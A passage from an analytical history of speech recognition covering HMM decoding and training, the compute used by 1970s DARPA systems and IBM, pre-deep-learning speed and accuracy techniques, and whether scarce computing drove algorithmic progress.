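| Path | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.2) | 0.032 | 1/7 |
| S, S, E | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.8) | 0.128 | 4/7 |
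| S, E, E | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2) × (1 × 0.8) | 0.064 | 2/7 |
| All paths | | 0.224 | 1 |

Viterbi search finds the best path without listing every path. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best way of reaching each state. After two frames, the best score is 0.32 for S and 0.08 for E. A path can reach E at the third frame in two ways. Coming from S gives 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, and staying in E gives 0.08 × 1 = 0.08. The search keeps the larger, multiplies it by 0.8 for the tone, and gets 0.128. It also records that this path came from S, so that it can recover the full path S, S, E at the end.

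The longer the recording, the more calculation Viterbi search avoids. If a two-state model could move freely between its states, three seconds of speech (300 frames) would have 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, but Viterbi search would need only four calculations per frame, or 1,200 in all. A real recogniser runs the same search over a network containing every word in its vocabulary, then traces back the best path to get the recognised words.

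In training, the transcript gives the words in a recording but not the frames in which each sound begins and ends. The forward-backward method therefore divides each frame among the states. Its forward pass resembles Viterbi search, but it adds the probabilities of all the ways of reaching a state, whereas Viterbi search keeps only the largest. For E at the third frame it computes (0.16 + 0.08) × 0.8 = 0.192, and adding the 0.032 for S gives the total of 0.224. A backward pass does the same from the end of the recording. Together, the two passes give the probability of each state at each frame, given the whole recording.

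At the second frame this probability is 5/7 for S and 2/7 for E, so the training program counts the frame as five-sevenths of an S and two-sevenths of an E. Over the three frames, S is credited with 13/7 of a frame, of which 12/7 is hiss, so its hiss probability rises from 0.8 to 12/13, or about 0.92. E is credited with 8/7, of which 6/7 is tone, so its tone probability becomes 0.75. These new values raise the total probability of the recording from 0.224 to 0.263. The program repeats the procedure until the gains are negligible. Real systems do the same with thousands of recordings and weighted averages of features, and nobody has to mark the boundaries between sounds by hand.

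### The false assumption about frames

The example multiplies the probabilities of separate frames, which is correct only if, given the state, each frame is independent of all the others. This is false for real speech, because 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds share 60% of their sound with the next window, and the speaker's voice and the microphone affect every frame in the recording.

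The assumption that frames are independent given the state makes the acoustic model overconfident. If one state fits each frame twice as well as another, the model favours it by 1,024 to 1 after ten frames. But ten nearly identical frames contain little more evidence than two or three. Developers compensate by scaling down the acoustic scores relative to those of the language model. Young describes rate-of-change features as another patch for the same problem, because they give each frame some information about its neighbours.

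Researchers also tried to remove the assumption. Segment models score a whole stretch of frames as one unit, which lets them describe how a sound changes over time. They have to consider every possible length for each segment, so decoding takes much more computation than with an HMM. Computation was only part of the difficulty. Young reported that their accuracy was also disappointing, and suggested that more precise segments might worsen the errors caused by stringing phones together like beads. He thought that HMM systems were "climbing to a local maximum" and that better solutions existed elsewhere.

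### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in a GMM recogniser goes into comparing frames with bell curves. For each feature the program subtracts the mean, squares the result, multiplies it by a stored number that depends on the variance, and adds it to a running total. That is four operations. For a system with 6,000 states and 16 curves per state, which is within Young's ranges, the count is

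6,000 states × 16 curves × 39 features × 4 operations × 100 frames ≈ 1.5 billion operations per second of speech.

Young's lowest figures give about 0.8 billion and his highest about 5 billion. None of these counts includes the search or the language model.

The system in this example has about 7.6 million parameters, nearly all of them means and variances, so it needs about 2 operations per parameter for each frame. A plain neural network has the same ratio, so the hypothetical network with 10 million parameters needs only a third more operations than this GMM system. Neural networks therefore did not inherently need much more computation for decoding than the method they later replaced.

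Few early researchers could have run such a system at full size. Suppose, as a round figure, that a good workstation of the early 1990s sustained 10 million arithmetic operations a second. The workstation would have needed 150 seconds for each second of speech, a real-time factor of 150, so a ten-minute telephone call would have taken 25 hours. Even a machine four times as fast would have had a factor of about 37. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Oh, yes, everything’s right on schedule, Fred*, recall that the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, did a little over a million multiplications a second. The 750 million multiplications in the count above would have taken it up to 12 minutes.

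Developers could use smaller models, skip most of the scores, or both. Only a small fraction of the states are plausible at any moment, so methods such as beam search, which drops unlikely paths early, can skip most states. The most accurate systems used some of the saved computing time for extra work. Cambridge University's entry in the government's March 2000 evaluation began with a basic pass that had a WER of 38.6% on telephone calls, including the harder calls between friends and relatives. Further passes with more detailed models, adjustments for each speaker and a combination of four models reduced the WER to 25.4%.

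Training takes less compute per frame than unrestricted decoding, because the transcript rules out most states. A ten-second recording of 30 words, with four phones to a word and three states to a phone, involves at most 360 states. Scoring them all at every frame takes about 90 million operations per second of speech. Twenty rounds of training on 300 hours would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting updates to the averages. That is about one-thirtieth of the 6.5 × 10¹⁶ needed to train the hypothetical network with 10 million parameters on the same amount of speech. The two designs therefore differ much more in training compute than in decoding compute. The ratio is rough because it depends on the assumed number of rounds and the size of the network.

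### DARPA's project of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech. DARPA, then called ARPA, funded it as the Speech Understanding Research project, with a budget of $15 million according to EBSCO. The goal was to interpret sentences correctly, which is easier in some ways than transcribing every word, because a system could mishear "the" and still retrieve the right document.

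Under the targets, a system had to accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It had to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and run in "a few times real time" on a machine that could execute 100 million instructions a second. The planners gave this "a moderate chance of success" by 1976.

*Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, which Reddy wrote at about the end of the project, translates the speed target into 300 million instructions for each second of speech. This unit measures the work a program does, whatever machine it runs on. Some instructions only move data rather than do arithmetic, but the comparison with a later GMM system is still informative. That system's 1.5 billion operations for one second of speech would have taken even the planners' assumed machine at least 15 seconds.

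*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, includes a comparison of the four final systems, reproduced from a 1979 survey by Wayne Lea. Two of the systems came from Carnegie Mellon, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the last came from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point in a sentence.

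| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | many | – | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets, and it used about a tenth of the allowed computing. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary report, gives its sentence accuracy as 91%. Harpy misinterpreted only 5% of sentences, though it made errors in 9%, presumably because some errors did not change the meaning. Reddy reports a word error rate of 3%.

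Harpy was not necessarily better than HWIM at recognising speech in general, because HWIM worked on a different subject and had to choose among about six times as many possible next words. The number of possible next words, or branching factor, is itself a poor guide to difficulty. Jelinek called it a "false measure" because it is a simple average over the grammar, and his group replaced it with perplexity, which accounts for the probability of each continuation. The fairest comparison is between Harpy and Hearsay-II, which Carnegie Mellon tested on the same task. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence, since Hearsay-II's 9% corresponds to two sentences out of 22. The threefold difference in computation is more convincing.

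The two systems used computing in very different ways. Hearsay-II had separate programs for units such as syllables, words and phrases, and these posted their guesses in a shared data store. A scheduler chose which guess to work on next, so that limited processing time went to the most promising ones. In one experiment with an earlier version, this scheduling cut the proportion of sentences with any error from 48% to 29% and took less than half as much processing time as running every program in turn.

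Harpy did most of its work in advance. A compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes. This took 13 hours on a PDP-10, the large computer the group used. To recognise a sentence, Harpy compared the sound with this network and kept only the paths close to the best one, so it typically had to match about 3% of the nodes.

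Erman and colleagues worked on Hearsay-II, so their explanation of why Harpy did better is worth taking seriously. They thought Harpy's efficiency let it examine more alternatives before discarding any, so it was less likely to throw away the right answer. Testing Harpy also took little computing, which allowed its developers to debug and tune it much more. This supports the argument by Lin and Heim at RAND that a shortage of computing limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. It also shows how greater speed can improve accuracy on the same machine.

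### Baker's Dragon

The HMM entered the project through Dragon, which Baker built as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon represented the grammar, the pronunciations and the sounds as one large Markov network with probabilities on its transitions. It searched every path through the network, so it always found the one that best fitted the sound according to its model.

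Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I, Carnegie Mellon's first system, because it did more computation. Over a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was 5 to 10 times slower and needed 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech. The computation grew in proportion to the number of states in the network, which was a serious obstacle to larger vocabularies. Dragon would have looked like a poor choice to anyone with little computing power.

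Harpy came from an attempt to find out which features of Dragon and Hearsay-I mattered. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, Harpy kept a network like Dragon's but removed the transition probabilities and followed only a few of the best paths. This limited search took much less computation than an exhaustive search of the same network, but it could not guarantee finding the best path.

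### IBM's group and its machines

IBM began work on speech because it expected to have plenty of computing to sell. Jelinek recalls that managers feared computers would one day be so fast that no customer would need better ones. Someone suggested that speech recognition would require "lots of computing cycles". A task force studied the idea in 1971, and the group started in early 1972. Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer.

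He and his colleagues treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker chooses the words, the channel turns them into sound, and the recogniser works out which words most likely produced that sound. The P(X|W)P(W) formula expresses the same idea. The group also introduced the terms "acoustic model" and "language model". IBM attended DARPA's project meetings but did not compete.

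The early IBM recogniser was far simpler than the GMM system described above. It replaced each frame with the nearest of 200 standard sounds, so each HMM state needed only a table of 200 probabilities. If IBM had used 39 features and three operations per comparison, finding the nearest sound would have taken about 2.3 million operations per second of speech, about 600 times fewer than computing the later system's GMM scores. But the reason Jelinek gave for the simplification was that it made the model's parameters easier to estimate. The group later replaced the tables with Gaussian mixtures.

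Jelinek describes the models and test sentences of the 1970s in detail, but doesn't say what machines ran the models or how long they took. The record is clearer for Tangora, which the group began in about 1978. It was meant to transcribe office correspondence with a 5,000-word vocabulary in essentially real time, using several of IBM's array processors, machines specialised for repetitive arithmetic. The group promised its management that it would achieve this by 1984 and, according to Jelinek, it did. Users had to pause between words, and the developers had to train the acoustic model separately for each user.

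By the late 1980s every member of the research staff had an IBM RT workstation, although Robert Mercer preferred a mainframe. Brown and Mercer remember the workstations as very slow, and say that decoding a ten-word sentence from French into English took ten minutes. Words can change order in translation, which makes the search different from the one in speech recognition, so this figure does not show how fast IBM's speech recogniser ran.

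The group also had unusual access to text. It could not find enough ordinary English with a small vocabulary, so it paid typists to copy out about a million words of children's books. The books' vocabulary was still too large, and the group settled on 1.5 million words of laser patents. Later it obtained about 100 million words of legal testimony, which hundreds of IBM employees had typed onto punched cards for the company's defence in an antitrust case.

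### Rich or poor in computing

IBM's speech group had a lot of computing for its day. It belonged to the largest computer company, had access to mainframes and special processors, and existed because IBM wanted uses for more computing. Carnegie Mellon was also well supplied for a university. It had PDP-10s and experimental computers with many processors, and one version of Harpy ran faster than real time on one of these experimental machines for several tasks. Neither group could run everything it wanted, but both had more computing than a small company or an ordinary university department could expect.

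Brown and Mercer credit the training method to Leonard Baum and others at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the American government. It was a general statistical method before anyone at IBM used it for speech, so its origin is little evidence either way on whether scarce computing produces ideas.

This history fits poorly with the claim that scarce computing caused the advances in algorithms. The field's most important early idea did not arise as a way of saving computing. Dragon used several times more computing than the system it outperformed, and IBM chose to work on speech recognition partly because it would use a lot. The effects of scarcity are easier to see in compromises such as requiring pauses between words, handling one speaker at a time and limiting the search. IBM was also short of training data, which was a second reason for some of the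 compromises. Shared states and simple sound tables helped with both shortages.

Harpy fits the claim better. Its designers started with an accurate method that needed a lot of computation and reduced that computation enough to make the method practical. Their search technique remained in use for decades. Scarce computing may well have encouraged this important gain in speed, even if it did not produce the statistical approach. Two laboratories are too few to settle the question, and because both had money, staff and data as well as computers, it is hard to say which advantage mattered most.

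### Sutton's account of the contest

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton writes that statistical methods using more computing beat methods based on expert knowledge in the DARPA contest. He identifies the winning methods as HMMs and credits their victory with gradually changing all of language processing.

The 1976 results do not match this description. The winner, Harpy, used the least computing of the four final systems. HWIM, which relied heavily on expert knowledge of language and phonetics, used almost 18 times as much. Harpy also contained a lot of human knowledge, including a handwritten grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how sounds change between words. Its acoustic templates came from recorded speech, but its designers had removed the transition probabilities that made Dragon a Markov model.

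The project included an HMM system, Dragon, which appeared in 1974 but was not among the final systems two years later. Jelinek nevertheless called it "clearly the best" of the project's recognisers, and classed Harpy with the systems that used templates and handwritten rules. His memory of the project is not reliable in every detail. He says it lasted six years and used sentences from the 1988 Resource Management test, whereas Harpy's task was document retrieval. Dragon's sentence error rate of 51% also makes it hard to rank above Harpy on results, though the tasks differed. He may have meant that Dragon's method was the best.

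Reddy's descriptions differ too. In his report from the 1970s, he wrote that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. In a much later history with Baker, he grouped Dragon, Harpy and Sphinx as systems in which every level of language was a hidden Markov process. The earlier description agrees with Lowerre's thesis and is probably more accurate for Harpy. The later one reflects a real similarity, since both Dragon and Harpy put all their knowledge into one network and searched for the best overall path through it.

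That similarity supports part of Sutton's argument. Harpy beat Hearsay-II with a simple, uniform search of many alternatives, while Hearsay-II depended on an elaborate arrangement of expert modules. Fully statistical HMM systems displaced both designs during the 1980s, as computers became faster and training data more plentiful. Sutton is therefore right about the direction of the field over the following decades, but he misstates the result of the contest. Reddy drew nearly the opposite lesson at the time. He thought the project was one of the few cases in AI in which extra knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

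## Speed and accuracy gains before deep learning

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the early 1990s, estimates that by about 1993 new search methods had made speech recognition at least a hundred times faster on the same machine, with little or no loss of accuracy. It adds that workstations had also become about a hundred times faster over the previous decade. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms and hardware therefore contributed equally to the speedup. Accuracy improved quickly on read speech but much more slowly on telephone conversations, where most new techniques removed a modest fraction of the errors and needed more computing or data.

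### Beam search and its price in errors

The beam search that Lowerre used in Harpy remained the basic way to save time. At every frame, the program finds the best-scoring partial path and drops every path that scores more than a fixed amount, called the beam width, below it. *Fast Speaker Independent Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (Woszczyna, 1998), a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, describes a recogniser with 65,000 words of about five phones each and three states per phone. Without a beam, it would have to update close to a million partial paths a hundred times a second.

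A narrow beam can discard the correct sentence if its beginning scores badly. Woszczyna measured the effect on 50 sentences of business news with a 7,500-word vocabulary. With a narrow beam, the system had a real-time factor of 0.74 and a WER of 22.3%. A wider beam raised the factor to 1.73 and cut the WER to 12.0%, so 2.3 times as much computing removed nearly half the errors.

Narrowing the beam can easily make a recogniser twice as fast, but it reduces accuracy, so a speed-up means little unless accuracy stays the same. *Efficient Algorithms for Speech Recognition* (Ravishankar, 1996), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, makes the same point and sets the harder goal of saving time and memory while keeping the accuracy of a research system.

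Beams also make the computing time unpredictable. When a recording differs a lot from the training speech, every path fits badly and none stands out, so the program keeps too many of them. It then spends the most time on the passages it is most likely to get wrong. Even on ordinary business news, Woszczyna's real-time factor ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 across sentences.

### Sharing work between words and states

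In a simple recogniser, every word has its own chain of states, so "stay", "state" and "station" each begin with a separate copy of the same three phones. A pronunciation tree keeps one copy of the shared beginning and branches where the words diverge. In Woszczyna's system, the tree reduced the number of word beginnings from 65,000 to 1,000. This saves a lot of time because a beam search prunes least effectively at the start of a word, when the program has processed too little audio to rule out many candidates.

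The tree makes the language model harder to use. The program can't identify a word, or look up its probability, until the search has gone far enough along a branch. If it waits until the last phone to apply the language model, it may already have chosen the wrong starting point for the word. Woszczyna found that this delay increased errors by about 12%.

Ravishankar recovered the lost accuracy with a further pass. He started from Sphinx-II, Carnegie Mellon's recogniser, and made its search about five times faster with a pronunciation tree. A "fast match" doubled the speed again by roughly estimating which phones were plausible at each moment, so that the search could ignore the others. The tree search also produced a lattice, a compact network of alternative words with their start and end times, which held about 1,000 word entries for a ten-second sentence. The program then rescored these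 entries more accurately and looked for the best path through the whole lattice.

The finished system was as accurate as the original, ran eight times faster and used a quarter of the memory. With a 20,000-word vocabulary on a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation, its real-time factor was about 3, which implies about 24 for the original.

Sphinx-II already shared much of its computation between states. According to Ravishankar, a 20,000-word vocabulary needed about 375,000 context-dependent states, which the developers grouped into 10,000 shared classes called senones. The program could therefore compute each senone's score once per frame, however many words used it.

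*Applying SPHINX-II to the DARPA Wall Street Journal CSR Task* (Alleva, Hon and colleagues, 1992) describes another kind of sharing, the semi-continuous model, in which all states draw on a common pool of bell curves and differ only in the weights they give them. The GMM system used earlier to count operations had 96,000 curves. With a shared pool of 256, a program would evaluate 375 times fewer curves per frame, though it would still have to combine them for each state. Sharing also helps accuracy when data are scarce, because more recordings contribute to each estimate.

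Systems with separate curves for each state needed other shortcuts. Woszczyna reports that most large recognisers spent 60 to 90% of their time evaluating these curves. Her original system had 3,000 mixtures of 32 curves in 48 dimensions and needed more than 900 million multiplications per second of speech. One shortcut was to replace the sum over a mixture with its largest term, since in so many dimensions the nearest curve usually dominates the sum. The program could then abandon a curve as soon as its accumulated distance exceeded the smallest found so far. This made recognition two to three times faster. The error rate did not change for women's speech and rose by 0.3 percentage points for men's.

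Gaussian selection saves more computation by grouping the curves into neighbourhoods in advance. For each frame, the program finds the closest neighbourhood, evaluates only the curves in it, and gives the remaining mixtures a rough default score. The approximation is poor if there are too few neighbourhoods, and finding the closest one takes too long if there are too many.

### Several passes over the same recording

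BBN, the company that had built HWIM for DARPA's 1970s project, saved the most computation by searching each recording twice. *Search Algorithms for Software-Only Real-Time Recognition with Very Large Vocabularies*, by Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues, described the method in 1993. The first pass runs forwards with simple models and stores a score for each word that could end at each frame. The second runs backwards with more detailed models. At any frame, the program can combine the backward score with the stored forward score to estimate how well the complete sentence will score, which lets it drop almost every path with little risk.

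With a 20,000-word vocabulary, an ordinary beam search took about 20 times as long as the speech, while the backward pass took about 1/60 as long as the speech. BBN describes this as a thousandfold speed-up, but it applies only to this second pass. The program still has to run the first pass, although that pass can be cruder because the second corrects its mistakes. The complete system only just ran in real time, so the overall gain was closer to 20-fold if both were timed on the same machine.

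The group also measured how computing time grew with the vocabulary V and fitted the formula

real-time factor = 0.04 × V^(1/3).

An eightfold increase in vocabulary would therefore only double the time. The formula is based on measurements at three vocabulary sizes between 1,500 and 20,000 words, so it is less certain for larger vocabularies.

DARPA had spent years funding special chips and parallel computers for speech because researchers assumed that real-time recognition would need them. Nguyen and colleagues recall that by the time engineers finished a chip, the algorithms had usually changed and ordinary processors had become much faster. In 1990, BBN's group decided that it could advance more quickly by changing the software. This is a fairly good example of slow machines leading to better algorithms, although the group could have used special hardware and chose software because it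 was quicker to improve.

| Work | Main techniques | Vocabulary | Real-time factor before | After | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Forward and backward passes | 20,000 | about 20 | 1 | little loss |
| Ravishankar | Tree, fast match, search of the lattice | 20,000 | about 24 | about 3 | none |
| Woszczyna | Beams, fewer curve calculations, skipped frames | 65,000 | 200 | 1 | loss within a set limit |

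Multiplying these gains together would be wrong because the systems used overlapping techniques and began from different starting points. Woszczyna's original recogniser, for example, already had a pronunciation tree. Her 200-fold gain also came with some loss of accuracy. The original system had a WER of about 9% on its evaluation set. In a timing test with a 7,500-word vocabulary, a fast version had a WER of 13.4% at roughly real time, although some of those errors presumably came from words outside the smaller vocabulary.

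Research systems used up the savings almost as fast as they appeared. Ravishankar notes that Resource Management, the 1,000-word test from the late 1980s, ran about ten times slower than real time on the processors of its day. By 1995, unlimited-vocabulary tasks such as transcribing radio news ran about a hundred times slower than real time on machines ten times as powerful. The computing needed for each second of speech had grown about a hundredfold in less than a decade.

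### Dragon's real-time strategy

Dragon Systems, which James and Janet Baker founded in 1982, made products for computers that customers already had. The Bakers had long planned for computers to get faster. According to Tufts Now's *Teaching a Computer to Hear* (2012), they estimated how much computing power speech transcription would need, assumed that chips would double in power about every two years, and concluded that transcription in close to real time was 25 to 40 years away.

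In the meantime, the Bakers sold recognisers that could run on the computers available. *Large Vocabulary Natural Language Speech Recognition in Software* (Baker and Baker, 1987) describes systems that ran mainly in software on a personal computer, with only a simple 2 MHz processor to help collect the sound. Each system had to learn its user's voice, and the user had to pause between words. The recogniser James Baker built as a student, also called Dragon, had not required pauses.

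Baker (1990) described a Dragon research project that aimed to recognize natural continuous speech in real time, with a vocabulary of at least 1,000 words. The project had no numerical target for the error rate, but errors had to be rare enough, and easy enough to correct, for the system to be useful in a real application. Dragon thus fixed the speed first and sought the best accuracy possible at that speed. Laboratories in the official evaluations competed on accuracy, and Woszczyna reports that they commonly took several hundred seconds to process each second of speech.

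In 1993, Dragon released dictation software for Windows that needed no special hardware, according to Speech Technology's *Dragon Slays Robot*. A later product, NaturallySpeaking, let users dictate without pausing. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) credits the Bakers with putting speech recognition on the desktop years before experts thought it possible. Dragon's advantage was that its software was accurate enough to be useful on an affordable computer. Running in real time usually reduced accuracy. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* says that real-time demonstrations typically had less than twice the WER of the best research systems, which could still mean many more errors.

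### Methods that reduced errors

Using a separate model for each phone in each context, instead of one model per phone, cut WER by about half, according to the same review. Extending the context across word boundaries cut WER by about another 20%. Short words such as "the" and "of" benefited most, but the search needed much more computation because the model for the end of each word now depended on the next word, which the program had not yet recognised. By 2004, IBM was using contexts of seven phones, with three on each side of the phone being modelled.

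Speaker adaptation adjusts the recogniser to an individual voice. Vocal tract normalisation corrects for differences in the length of the throat and mouth. A shorter tract shifts the resonances of speech to higher frequencies. The program therefore tries stretching or compressing the frequency scale by several factors and keeps the one that makes the speaker's recording most probable.

Maximum likelihood linear regression, or MLLR, changes the acoustic model instead. It moves the centre μ of each bell curve to

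μ′ = Aμ + b,

with the same matrix A and offset b for a large group of curves. With 39 features, A and b contain 1,560 numbers, whereas the 96,000 curves in the earlier example have more than 3.7 million coordinates for their centres. A few minutes of speech may therefore be enough to adapt curves that the speaker has never used. The program normally needs a first pass to guess what the speaker said before it can estimate A and b, so adaptation adds to the decoding time.

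*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* describes an early adaptation experiment with four speakers, whose native languages were Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and British English. An American recogniser made eight times as many errors on their speech as on that of native speakers of American English. Adapting it with two minutes of speech from each person cut their errors to a fifth. Four speakers are too few for a reliable average, but the effect was very large.

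Discriminative training changes the goal of training. The usual method makes the recorded sound as probable as possible under the correct transcript W, and ignores how well wrong transcripts fit. Maximum mutual information training, or MMI, maximises

log [ P(X|W) P(W) / Σ P(X|V) P(V) ],

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts V. Suppose the correct sentence scores 0.003 and its only rival 0.006. The correct one then has a probability of one-third. Ordinary training might double both scores, which looks like an improvement but leaves the wrong sentence ahead. MMI would prefer to leave the correct score at 0.003 and lower the rival's to 0.001, because the correct sentence would then have a probability of three-quarters.

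To compute the sum, the program must recognise all of the training speech. At a real-time factor of 10, one pass over 2,000 hours would take a single machine more than two years. Developers reduce the computation by making a lattice of likely alternatives once and reusing it in later rounds. Minimum phone error (MPE) training uses the same alternatives but maximises the expected number of correct phones, so a nearly correct transcript gets partial credit.

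IBM extended the idea to the features themselves. Povey, Kingsbury and colleagues (2005), in *fMPE*, calculate how strongly each frame x belongs to each of a very large number of bell curves, collect the results in a long list h(x), and add a correction:

y = x + M h(x).

MPE training sets the millions of numbers in the matrix M, about as many as the acoustic model contains. Despite the matrix's size, the method was reportedly resistant to overfitting, which means learning details of the training recordings that don't carry over to new speech.

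System combination works because different recognisers make different mistakes. A program called ROVER lines up their transcripts word by word and takes a vote, sometimes weighted by each system's confidence. If the outputs are "train to leads", "rain to Leeds" and "train to Leeds", the majority at each position gives "train to Leeds", although two of the three contain an error. The method needs as much computing as all the recognisers together. NIST (2000) included a combination of several laboratories' outputs in its March 2000 telephone speech results, and recomputed it after AT&T and BBN corrected faults in their entries.

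### The size of the accuracy gains

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that WER on read speech in DARPA's programme had fallen by a factor of five in five years, and gives the effects of several individual changes.

| Change | Approximate reduction in WER |
|---|---|
| Separate models for phones in context | 50% |
| Features for the rate of change of the sound | 50% |
| Context across word boundaries | 20% |
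| Better estimation and smoothing of probabilities | 20% |

If these reductions multiplied, they would leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%, of the original errors, a sixfold improvement. The agreement with the fivefold fall is partly luck, because the individual figures come from different experiments and some of the work predates the five years in question. The review also credits shared recordings, better language models and faster experiments. Faster searches and workstations let researchers finish a large experiment overnight and change the system the next day, so gains in speed also improved accuracy.

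Restricting the task could affect accuracy as much as improving the methods. *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1990) reports that Sphinx had a word error rate of 4.3% on a Resource Management test when a simple grammar limited which words could follow each other, and 19.9% without the grammar.

On telephone speech, the later passes of Cambridge University's March 2000 system removed 34% of the errors left by its basic pass, but such systems needed a lot of computing. Woodland and Evermann (2000), in *CUED HTK Large Vocabulary Recognition Systems*, a page updated until 2003, reported that one of the group's full systems took 190 hours to process an hour of speech. A faster version had an error rate only 5 to 7% higher in relative terms, which means that much of the computing reduced errors only slightly.

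Progress from one evaluation to the next was slower. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) tested the new Cambridge system on the 1998 evaluation's calls and found that all the changes together reduced the error rate by 11% in relative terms. The changes included MMI training, better adaptation, probabilities for alternative pronunciations, and a method that chose words by their individual probabilities instead of choosing the best whole sentence. Cambridge had also enlarged its training set in the meantime. In the March 2001 evaluation, the group had the lowest error rate of any entrant, 24.6%, but this evaluation used a new set of calls (Woodland, Hain and colleagues, 2001).

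IBM's 2004 system made a larger advance. *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, by Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues, reports a relative reduction in error rate of about 21% on the 2003 test. It attributes the reduction to fMPE, longer phone contexts, bell curves that allow for correlations between features, and systems that adapt to each other's output. IBM also used 2,100 hours of training speech in every component, so the gain was not purely algorithmic.

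### The growth of training data

Laboratories had far less transcribed telephone speech in 2000 than in 2004. Cambridge's 2000 training set contained 248 hours of Switchboard calls and 17 hours of CallHome, according to *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002). IBM had 2,100 hours in 2004, almost eight times as much.

On Resource Management, error rates had been inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, so quadrupling the data halved the WER. If telephone speech had followed that rule, eight times as much data would have removed about 65% of the errors without any new methods. Even with new methods, the best reported WER fell by only about 21% between 2000 and 2004 (from 19.3% to 15.2%, on different calls). *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* had warned that the rule might be peculiar to Resource Management,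 whose test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. Doubling the data for the *Wall Street Journal* test had produced no significant improvement.

Returns like these led Roger Moore to ask how much speech a recogniser would need if nothing else changed. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, Moore (2003) accepted that more data almost always helped and that systems trained on large collections easily beat those designed around phonetic knowledge. But these systems still performed well below human listeners. He extrapolated that error-free transcription would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, an estimate that Grace reprints.

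That is 300 to 5,000 times IBM's collection, or eight to twelve more doublings. Three doublings had taken about four years. The cost of transcription would have been a serious obstacle, since even the cheaper of the two careful services in the 2022 Switchboard study, at $1.25 a minute, would charge $45 million for 600,000 hours. The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling cuts the error rate by the same number of percentage points until it reaches zero, which is unlikely because the last errors tend to be the hardest to remove. It is therefore only a rough estimate of how little the methods of 2003 would have gained from more data alone.

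### Experiments with artificial speech

More data can't fix a model that makes false assumptions about speech. Researchers who had worked on HMM recognisers measured how many errors those assumptions caused by generating artificial data that fit the assumptions and testing an ordinary recogniser on it.

At Dragon, McAllaster and Gillick (1999) trained models on fabricated speech. They concluded in *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data* that the standard training methods were remarkably good at recovering the fabricated speech's underlying structure, which made it less likely that poor training was the main cause of errors on real speech.

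Wegmann and Larry Gillick took the idea further in 2010 by comparing real speech with simulated and resampled speech. To simulate a recording, a program starts with a transcript, follows the HMM's states through it, and draws each frame from the bell curves of the current state. To resample one, it collects real frames for each state and draws from them at random. Resampled frames are real sounds, so they don't have to fit the bell curves, but neighbouring frames no longer depend on each other. When the researchers removed this dependence, the error rate became negligible.

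*Don't multiply lightly* (Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann, 2011) starts with an experiment that simulates everything, then replaces one simulated component at a time with its real counterpart, such as the actual time spent in each state. The rise in WER after each replacement measures how much the corresponding assumption reduces accuracy. The title refers to the way an HMM multiplies the probabilities of frames as if they were independent.

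The results suggest that the independence assumption is the main source of errors, more than the shape of the bell curves. But they do not show that a model without the assumption would make almost no errors on real speech. If a speaker's vowel sounds slightly like another vowel, all ten of its frames are shifted toward that other vowel. Resampling replaces them with frames from ten different occasions, whose differences tend to cancel out. The artificial recording therefore contains more evidence about the vowel than the real one did, and even a perfect model would make fewer errors on it.

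This work also suggests why discriminative training helped. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012), in *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*, argue that it compensates for the model's false assumption of independence. After such training, the bell curves may describe the sounds less accurately, but their scores lead to fewer wrong choices. Scaling down the acoustic scores and adding features for the rate of change offset the same fault, so several of the field's accuracy gains came from compensating for one known weakness in the model.

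### Whether the algorithmic gains were limited

Before deep learning, better algorithms made searches tens to hundreds of times faster, and developers could run systems with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words on single workstations. Some of the reported speed-ups reduced accuracy, but Ravishankar's eightfold gain did not.

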